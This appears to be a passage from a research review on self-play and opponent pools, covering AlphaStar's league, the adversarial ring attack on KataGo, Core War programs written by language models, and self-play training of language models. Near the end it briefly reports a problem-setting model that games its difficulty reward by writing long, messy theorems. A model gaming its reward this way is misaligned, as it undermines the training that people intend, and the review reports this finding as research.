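If the pool starts with C, the first new policy is B. B beats C, so the mix becomes B alone, and the next policy is A. With all three in the pool, the mix is again three parts A, one part B and three parts C. No response can beat it, so the process stops instead of returning to C. In a game with more than three strategies, the process would continue if the learner could find a new strategy that beat the mix.

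Finding such a strategy is the hard part, since the table covers only the strategies that earlier training has discovered. Filling in the table also takes more computation as policies are added, because K policies for each of n players give K^n entries.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how narrowly agents adapt to the ones they train with. Pairs of agents learned laser tag, in which an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They trained several pairs identically except for the random numbers, then matched agents from different pairs. The two agents' combined reward fell by 34% on one map and by 72% on a larger one. With a version of response oracles that trains several levels of policy in parallel, the drops were only 6% and 15%. These figures measure how well the agents' habits fit together, not which agent would win, but they show that the agents had learned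 a good deal that was useful only with a familiar partner.

Balduzzi and colleagues developed a variant of response oracles that encourages each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, so that the pool becomes more varied. They tested it in games where players divide limited resources between several contests, and where strategies beat one another in many cycles. The variant did better than ordinary response oracles, and both did much better than self-play.

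### AlphaStar and its exploiters

StarCraft II is difficult for self-play even without cycles. Players see only what their own units can see, and they have about 10^26 possible actions at each step. New strategies are also hard to discover through small changes. An agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse if it starts building aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them.

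According to Vinyals and colleagues, DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalised it for straying too far from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a human strategy. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent was rated 418. AlphaStar therefore doesn't show what competition can produce without human data.

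After imitation came the league, a pool with 12 learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. It grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The learning agents had different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's "races" (factions with different units), learned to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players. The other 15% went to old versions that they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
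- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter that beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, left a frozen copy in the league. It then went back to the network that imitated humans and looked for another weakness.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. They sometimes started again too.

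When a main agent played past players, it met the difficult ones more often. If it beat an opponent with probability x, it chose that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a higher p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. With p = 2 and win rates of 90%, 50% and 10% against three opponents, it would play them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. The agent therefore often plays against a rare strategy that exploits one of its weaknesses, which it might seldom meet if it chose opponents uniformly.

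In a test with one map and one race, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. In the full league, the mix of players that no player so far could beat on average consisted mostly of recent ones. One player stayed in the mix for five days before newer agents completely outclassed it. This is fairly good evidence of escalation, though only among strategies that the league had found.

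AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server, compared with 84% for agents that had only imitated humans. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues say these games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later league that gives its exploiters specific goals, which makes them much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

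### Games shaped like spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests an explanation, based on where cycles occur, for why Go needed only self-play when StarCraft needed a league. The paper compares a game to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at its upper end because few strategies are excellent, and narrow at the bottom because few lose to everything. It is wide in the middle because a great many strategies are mediocre.

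They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Each Go player could use its early moves as a code to announce a number. Both players would then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists the winner for each pair, and the loser would resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even noughts and crosses has a cycle of 47. Nobody would play like this, but a learning program might get stuck in a cycle of less artificial strategies.

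To look for the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues took about 1,000 search programs for each of several games. The programs varied in strength, and some were designed to lose. The researchers found the unbeatable mix of programs, removed the programs in it, and repeated the process with the rest. The number of programs removed at each stage gives the width. In the games that people play for fun, including Go on a 3-by-3 board, the width was greatest at middling skill. In Blotto, a game of dividing resources that theorists study, the width kept growing with skill.

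They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes. Each pool started with the weakest programs, and each new member had to beat the pool on average. With small pools, learning went in cycles. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the pool reached the best programs in almost every case.

On this account, a learner that starts at a higher skill level needs a smaller pool of opponents. Search lifts a Go program above much of the wide middle of the spinning top, and imitating people does the same for a StarCraft agent. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two programs. Czarnecki and colleagues inferred how much of the spinning top each program had to explore from how complicated its training was, so they can't use that inference as evidence that the training had to be complicated.

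### How a weak player beat KataGo

If cycles shrink near the top, a Go program far above human level should be safe from weak opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which also learned by self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the inside of KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position and use it to plan ahead. It trained first against old, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

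The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule to block this strategy and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

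This second adversary won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. But it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the wins form a cycle that includes a superhuman program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. People have since used the same attack on several other strong Go programs.

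Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the spinning-top account, and it does count against the simplest version, in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy below. But Czarnecki and colleagues expect real games to depart from that version, and claim only that each group of strategies as a whole does at least as well as the groups below it. Their samples also came mostly from general search programs that were not trained to exploit a particular opponent. A perfect player would not lose to the ring attack, so the spinning top may still be narrow at its very tip, but KataGo was further from perfect play than its results against people suggested.

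### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Go AIs are hard to defend against adversaries, even though a beginner can learn to avoid the ring attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Two protected well against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
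| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made practice positions (December 2023) | Offering a capture that leads into a trap | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, found by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

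KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with rings. One of the new attacks on this defence didn't use a ring. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The second defence was a deliberate arms race. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries. Adversaries generally did better against earlier defenders than against later ones, which would count as escalation in a time-shift test.

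But the defender learned to deal with each attack it met without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. Every adversary in the race used a ring and varied details such as its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat the defender in 81% of games. More search helped a lot in this case, cutting the same attacker's win rate to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps per move.

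The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's use of a convolutional neural network. Such a network analyses the board by combining information from small patches, which might make a long ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached top human level but had the same weakness. At a low search setting, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, even though that adversary had never trained against it.

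### Strength against one's own kind

With the network type largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out a problem with deep learning in general. In self-play, both sides have the same skills and the same blind spots. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, their games contain no examples from which the network could learn that rings are vulnerable. Millions more games may therefore improve the rest of its play without fixing this weakness.

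Memory in Avida's parasites drove hosts to new functions because the parasites kept attacks that had once worked. A pool of past versions would not necessarily help a Go program in the same way, because it cannot preserve an attack that none of those versions discovered. Some agent has to search for that attack, and its objective should be something other than playing well. AlphaStar's main exploiters and the Go adversaries both succeed by beating the specific agents they target, even with a strategy that would fail against others.

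Where attackers start their search also matters. AlphaStar's exploiters repeatedly restarted from a network that had learned many human strategies. In the nine-round race, each Go adversary instead started from the previous one, which may help explain why they all used rings. Finding new attacks in that race also took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so training against a wide variety of attacks would require a lot of computation.

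KataGo still beats the best human players in ordinary games, including players who have never faced it. But those results measure its skill against opponents who are trying to play good Go. They are weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who have studied it and are willing to play badly.

The ring attack was still a standard example in late 2025, when *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* cited it alongside newer ways to find and reduce such weaknesses. One of them, MADRID, searches for situations in which a trained agent does badly, without training an adversary. Another, MAESTRO, trains agents on chosen combinations of opponent and environment, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain settings.

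Researchers also continue to work on response oracles, for instance in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the policies as readable programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest that response oracles might find strategies like the ring attack and train agents to resist them, but they did not try this in Go.

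## Core War: programs written by language models to beat one another

In Avida and hide-and-seek, the contest limited what competition could produce. Core War, a game from 1984, has much looser limits because the competitors are programs that can contain almost any instructions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to study an arms race in which a language model writes the programs.

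### A fight inside one memory

Players write programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator puts two or more warriors at random places in a circular memory, which usually has 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The warriors take turns executing one instruction at a time. Each warrior begins with one process, a marker for the instruction it will execute next, and can create more. A process dies when it reaches an invalid instruction, and a warrior wins when all its opponents' processes are dead.

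Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' instructions and its own. Andersen (2001), in *The Garden*, describes four common strategies:

- An imp is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell and then runs there. It turns other programs into imps, so it often ties but cannot win.
- A bomber scatters invalid instructions through memory without looking for its opponents.
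- A scanner looks for signs of an opponent and then overwrites that area.
- A paper keeps copying itself to new places, so that many copies run at once.

Extra processes do not give a warrior more turns, but an opponent has to stop every one of them.

Redcode can express any computation, given enough memory and time, so in principle a warrior can use any strategy that a programmer could write down. Kumar and colleagues limited each warrior to 100 instructions and each battle to 80,000 time steps. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that such limits leave only a finite number of possible matches. But there are more than 10^1,100 possible programs of 100 instructions, so a race that slows down after a few thousand attempts has not run out of programs to try. That makes Core War a fairer test of an unbounded race than a game with a short list of moves.

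### How Digital Red Queen works

The method takes its name from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for the hypothesis that species have to keep adapting merely to keep up with their competitors. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior. In the main experiment, a person had written it.
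2. Ask the language model to edit an existing warrior in a way that might improve it, or occasionally to write a new one.
3. Run the result in the same memory as the earlier winners, 20 times from different starting positions, and calculate its average score.
4. Place it in a grid according to how many processes it started and how much of the memory it used. Each square of the grid keeps only the best warrior found with that kind of behaviour.
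5. Pick a warrior from the grid at random and repeat from step 2.
6. At the end of the round, add the best warrior to the list of opponents and begin the next round.

The grid, which comes from a method called MAP-Elites, keeps unusual warriors that are weak now but might lead to better ones. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with a single square, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

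The score rewards both surviving and killing. In a battle of N warriors over T time steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally. Two warriors that both survive to the end therefore get 1 point each. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, keeps the same weights from the first round to the last. Each request gives it a Redcode manual, some example programs and usually a warrior to edit. The model supplies the mutations and the simulator does the selecting. All the progress is in the collection of programs, whereas training by self-play changes the network itself.

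Opponents also stay fixed once they have won their own rounds, so only the newest warrior adapts. This is closer to training a Go program against its past versions than to the arms race between snakes and newts, where both sides can respond.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds as a baseline. For each of 294 human-written warriors, they ran a 1,000-step search for a program that beat it. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one of these specialists, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. Without any search, a warrior written by the model beat only 1.7% on average, and eight attempts together beat 22.1%.

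Individually, the specialists were much weaker, each beating or tying with only 27.9% of the human warriors on average. Most apparently exploited one opponent, like the Go adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

The main experiment ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors. Kumar and colleagues then tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. Each run had included only one human-written program, its starting warrior, so nearly all the test opponents were new. Winners from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these opponents on average. One of the best beat 80.1% and beat or tied with 84.5%. Competing against its own predecessors therefore made a lineage better against unfamiliar opponents, which a single round of search mostly failed to do.

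But these scores are weak evidence of how the warriors compare with strong human-written ones. Core War players often use the Wilkies benchmark, in which a warrior fights 100 battles against each of 12 chosen opponents, with three points for a win and one for a tie. Its score is the average number of points per opponent, from 0 to 300. Andersen wrote in 2001 that most decent human-written warriors easily score over 100. An anonymous participant in the discussion on frontpage ran what they called a quick and dirty check of the two warriors that Kumar and colleagues chose as examples, one of which was the 80% winner. They scored 34 and 85, while a warrior from an older evolution program that used no language model had scored 93. If that check is right, many of the 317 test warriors were probably weak.

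### Fewer cycles with a longer memory

Kumar and colleagues varied how many earlier winners each new warrior had to face. They counted a cycle whenever three warriors beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Facing the last ten winners instead of only the latest one reduced cycles by 77%. This fits the experience with opponent pools in StarCraft.

More surprisingly, warriors became more general at every history length, even when they faced only the latest winner. One possible reason is that every round began with all the previous winners in the grid, so the search could build on old programs even if new ones no longer had to beat them. This would also let an old winner return unchanged whenever it beat the latest one, which may help explain the cycles.

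### Similar behaviour, different code

The 96 runs started from different warriors and had no contact with one another, yet their winners came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the 317 human warriors. The variation in these lists between runs shrank as the rounds went on, but the variation in the warriors' code, measured with a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, stayed about the same. Sakana AI, which did the work with MIT, compares this in its web summary, *Digital Red Queen*, to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

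Some of this convergence follows from the warriors' improvement. If two unrelated warriors each succeed against a random half of their opponents, they will get the same result against 50% of them. If each succeeds against a random 80%, they will get the same result against 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). There is also some evidence of a more specific similarity, as one of the researchers wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the runs moved towards similar memory use and numbers of processes. The highest-scoring squares in the grid belonged to warriors that started many processes and used little memory, which makes sense because many processes are hard to kill whatever the opponent does.

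The lack of convergence in code is harder to interpret. A text comparison may treat two programs as different because the model gave them different labels and comments. A simple statistical model given only the numerical summary of the code explained about 46% of the variation in how many human warriors a program could beat or tie with. The code of good warriors must therefore have had something in common, even if the programs as a whole remained varied.

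### Open-ended growth or a good general strategy?

The results look more like slow convergence on a good general strategy than the "open-ended" adversarial coevolution described in Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Part of this slowdown comes from the algorithm, which, when run with a full history, keeps the starting warrior and all the winners as opponents. The first winner makes up half of the next round's opponents, but the nineteenth makes up only a twentieth, so each new winner changes the problem less than the one before.

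The convergence was also weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and Kumar and colleagues fitted it with a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, the change from round 10 to round 20 is only as large as the change from round 1 to round 2. The full runs seem to have lasted 20 rounds, since 96 of them produced 1,920 grids. Much longer runs might produce something that breaks the pattern.

The test cannot show unlimited growth, because a warrior that beats all 317 human opponents cannot score any higher. A rising score also doesn't show that new kinds of strategy are appearing. The example that Kumar and colleagues chose for its originality combines copying itself with bombing, and human players had used both for decades. The experiment does show that a race can build general skill at a game while reducing the variety of ways to play it.

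### What the model already knew

A language model starts with an advantage over blind mutation, since most random changes to a program break it. The hobbyist bvowk (2003) reported that evolving a warrior without a language model took very roughly 30 billion tries, using about eight processors for nearly three months. The warrior entered an online ranking of mostly human-written warriors in 16th place. By comparison, a single round for Kumar and colleagues' specialists took 1,000 steps. The two results are not equivalent, because bvowk's warrior had to hold its place against some of the best human players. Blind evolution could also do better than 16th place. In *Evolver rules the 94nop!!!* (Fizmo), a later newsgroup thread, players congratulated bvowk on an evolved warrior that had entered the same ranking in second place.

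It is unclear how much of GPT-4.1 mini's contribution came from knowledge of Core War and how much from general coding skill. The test warriors came from public collections, so some may have been in the model's training data. But its 1.7% success rate without search suggests that it could not simply recall good ones, and larger models did no better in early trials. Kumar and colleagues did not run the same search with random mutations, which would have been the most direct way to measure what the model added.

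Language models can also revise their own programs without an evolutionary search. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models from 2025 rewrote their code between rounds of six games, including Core War, after reading records of the last round. None of the models tested finished a ladder of 264 human-written Core War programs. Across all the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. This is partly because losses come more often against strong opponents, but Yang and colleagues also found that models misread the records and used untested changes. Digital Red Queen relies less on its model's judgement because it discards edits that fail in the simulator.

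### Several models, and other games

All 96 runs of Digital Red Queen used the same model, so they may have converged partly because that model tends to make the same kinds of edit. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran the algorithm with four newer models. Each model worked either alone, alongside three copies of itself, or alongside the three other models. In the groups, each member searched separately but sent its winners to the others as opponents and as material for new warriors. The total number of requests was about the same in every case. These are the highest average shares of human test warriors that the winners beat or tied with:

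| Model | Alone | With copies of itself | With the other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

Every model did best when mixed with other models, but most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Mixing had a clearer effect on variety. The mixed models together filled 80.6% of the squares in the grid, compared with 63.0% for a model alone and 59.0% for four copies of the same model. A single model's tendencies evidently leave parts of the game unexplored. Donaghy and Rastogi did not test whether separate mixed groups also converge on similar behaviour.

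A growing list of opponents has also helped outside Core War. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models improve programs for a game of capture the flag between teams of three simulated boats. Their system added each new champion to the list of opponents and gave extra weight to whichever opponent was hardest for the current champion. Its programs won 61.7% of games against opponents they had not faced before. Programs from a rival system, which used the same language model but fixed opponents, won 78.0% of games against familiar opponents and only 34.2% against new ones, much like the specialists in Core War.

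Both systems got the same number of edits in this comparison, but Li and colleagues' system also played more test games, so the opponents may not explain the whole difference. Some of the winning programs used tactics that were missing from the hand-written programs they started from. One was simulating several moves ahead, a standard technique that was probably in the language model's training data. The final program came first in a contest on real boats and third in the simulated one.

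*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a race in which both sides adapt. Coding agents write programs to attack or defend simulated robots, including a self-driving car. In each generation, the attackers see the latest defence and the defender sees the latest attacks, then they all write new programs at the same time. The same defence has to work against every attacker, so specialising against one is not enough.

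## Language models trained against themselves and each other

In Core War, only the programs improved. Other researchers use competition to train the language model itself, hoping it will reason better in general. They have a model play games against itself, or have one model set problems for another to solve. A few researchers keep the model fixed and let agents built on it develop alongside the programs that judge or test them.

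Transfer is easier to measure in language models than in hide-and-seek agents, because researchers can give a model the same mathematics and science tests before and after training.

### Noughts and crosses as practice in reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move, but only the final result determines its reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

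The training included no mathematics problems, yet the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. ("4B" means the model has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network.) The 8B version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. A 7B model from DeepSeek that was already good at reasoning gained only 1.4 points, from 60.4%.

Training against a changing opponent seems to have helped. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from never winning to winning 62.5% of games, but its test scores stopped improving once it had learned to exploit that opponent. Liu and colleagues also note that the self-play model kept winning 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. This is weak evidence of continued learning, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about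 half its games.

Self-play worked only when the training method subtracted each player's average result from that player's result in each game. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The first player's average is then 0.4 and the second's is −0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

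*Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins and losses does not favor reasoning useful outside the game. It gives extra weight to games in which the model reasons in more general ways, and reports further gains in competition mathematics.

### More games, and a stronger teacher

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent experiment of this kind. A language model wrote 26 new two-player games, and a second model programmed each game again from its written rules. If the two versions ever gave different winners, the researchers rejected the game. Together with SPIRAL's three games and many changes to rules and board sizes, this produced 336 variants.

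Training had two stages. The smaller model first imitated a larger one, Qwen3-32B, that was playing against itself, and then improved through its own self-play. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests:

| Training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8% |
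| Imitating the teacher on the larger set of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for the other 2.4. In the three other models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. It might have added more if it had come first, but the experiment did not test that order. The second row suggests that the models learned mainly from the teacher's written reasoning. Ordinary problems worked nearly as well as games for this model and better for one of the others.

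The variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. For the same number of recorded games, imitating play from 23 families of games instead of four raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all the families included, using more than about 1,000 recorded games made little difference.

### One model sets problems for another

A game limits what a model can practise, but a model that writes its own problems can in principle ask about anything. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. Each round works as follows:

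1. The Challenger receives a fixed instruction to write a new and difficult mathematics problem.
2. The Solver answers the problem ten times. The program treats the most common answer as correct, since nobody has supplied the real one.
3. The Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It earns 1 if five of the ten agree, 0.2 if nine agree and nothing if all ten do. The program deducts a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch.
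4. After a few training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
5. The Solver trains on these problems and earns 1 whenever it gives the answer that won the earlier vote.

The Challenger's reward depends on the Solver's current ability. As the Solver improves, problems it used to answer inconsistently become easy and no longer earn a reward, so the Challenger has to find harder ones.

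### Why a problem solved half the time teaches most

Training compares each attempt at a problem with the average attempt at the same problem. Suppose the Solver succeeds with probability p and a success scores 1. The average score is then p, so a success is 1 − p above average and a failure is p below it. The average squared difference, which measures how strongly the attempts push the model in one direction or another, is

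p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

R-Zero's Solver makes five attempts at each problem during training. The last column shows how often those five would include both a success and a failure:

| Chance of success | Success counts | Failure counts | p(1 − p) | Mixed results in five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 | never |
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 41% |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 94% |
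| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 41% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | never |

p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, so an equally skilled opponent is the most informative one in a game of pure skill for the same reason. R-Zero's training method rescales the scores for each problem, which removes much of the difference in their size between problems with mixed results. A middling problem then helps mainly because its five attempts are more likely to include both successes and failures.

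The case for exactly 50% is less firm. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the distance between the Solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the Solver's success rate. This lower bound is largest when p is one half, but the distance itself may be largest elsewhere. Other systems give the largest rewards for problems that the solver rarely gets right.

Agreement among a Solver's answers is also a flawed measure of difficulty. The answers may differ because a problem is hard, or because it is ambiguous or makes no sense.

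### What R-Zero gained

According to R-Zero's tables, which give somewhat different gains from its text, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3% to 31.2% on three tests of general reasoning. With an untrained Challenger, it reached only 45.0% in mathematics, so training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the mathematics gain, compared with about a third for the 8B model. Removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by more than three points.

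Huang and colleagues also tested Solvers on problems from different rounds, much as biologists test bacteria against phages from different times. They took 200 problems from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct:

| Problems from | Untrained model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 3 | Voted answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 79% |
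| Round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

The problems seem to have become harder. The first Solver did 12 points worse on problems from round 3 than on those from round 1. The untrained model did only 4 points worse, so part of the first Solver's drop may reflect unfamiliarity. It is less clear whether the Solver improved, because a gain of two or three points on 200 problems could be chance.

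### Letting a computer check the answers

A system can avoid relying on a vote if it sets problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short Python programs and then solves puzzles about them. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs each program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same result both times, and later checks the model's answer.

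The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. For any other problem, the reward is 1 minus the model's success rate, so a problem it solves one time in ten gives a reward of 0.9 and one it solves half the time gives 0.5.

Larger versions of Qwen2.5-Coder gained more on tests of programming and mathematics that were not part of training. The models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Most of the gain remained when the model was not trained to set better problems. In a test with the ordinary 7B model, the full method raised the average from 39.8% to 46.8%, while training the model only to solve problems raised it to 45.4%. Leaving out some types of puzzle, or not showing the model its earlier problems when it wrote new ones, lowered the average by at least three points.

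*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to questions that require searching for information. The setter gets less reward for simple questions as the solver improves, so it moves to questions that take more steps to answer.

### How long the gains last

R-Zero improved its 4B model for three rounds, but performance fell sharply in the fourth. Its 0.6B model peaked after one round. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with the 4B model. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9.

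Wrong answers may explain part of the decline, since the vote became less reliable as problems became harder, but they cannot explain all of it. In another sample, the 0.6B model started to decline when 71% of its training answers were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. Results were worse when one model filled both roles, with accuracy peaking after the first round and more of the voted answers being wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

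Another cause is that the problems stop being new. R-Zero penalises similar problems only within a batch, so a Challenger can return to old types in a later round. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes this cycling and finds that Challengers also repeat the same reasoning in different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of problems stagnates early in training and that standard measures based on wording don't detect this.

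Wang and colleagues measure novelty by training a small language model on the text from one round and then testing how much worse it predicts the text from the next. The difference reached zero in round 3 of their long run, just before accuracy peaked. The method resembles that of Hughes and colleagues' observer, who looks for later items that are harder to predict. But it tests only whether the text is new, so a setter that produced nonsense could also score well.

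Setters can also learn to earn their reward without posing useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that a setter rewarded only for difficulty drifted towards long, messy theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The solver could prove many of the setter's theorems but learned little from doing so.

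The solver can also stop the arms race. With one common training method, Bailey and colleagues saw the solver's attempts at a problem become nearly identical. It then solved each problem on either every attempt or none, so the setter received no reward and could not learn which problems were useful.

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues designed a system to avoid these failures and ran it for 200 rounds, far longer than R-Zero. They began with 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each problem that the solver has not yet proved, a setter writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new problem is. The setter's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

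They compared this with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. Fitted curves suggest that self-play would eventually reach a success rate 7% higher. Self-play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved, though it had twice as many attempts. This is the best evidence that setting new problems can take a model past the point where training on a fixed set of problems stalls.

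Each part of the system helped. When the setter did not see the unsolved problems and had no guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training. An untrained setter helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the problems that setter could write. Removing only the guide lowered the predicted final success rate from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty in the curves.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had proved more of the problems than a 671B model proves in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made roughly 1,900 attempts for every problem on the list, including its attempts at practice problems. It was also trained on the same problems it was scored on, so the result reflects repeated attempts at those problems more than general ability.

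*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network. It shows that, in theory, if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially even when the setter moves through it at random. But that count includes pointless theorems, so Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the setter away from them.

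### Self-made problems against human ones

Whether a model learns more from its own problems than from a good collection of human ones depends on which models are compared. Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7B Absolute Zero model scored 50.4%, against 48.6% for the best rival trained on human-selected problems. But their model started from the programming version of Qwen, and the rival started from the ordinary version. Absolute Zero scored only 46.8% when it started from the ordinary version, though it was well ahead among models that started from the programming version. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on human-selected problems produced a score of 20.5%, compared with 19.2% for Absolute Zero.

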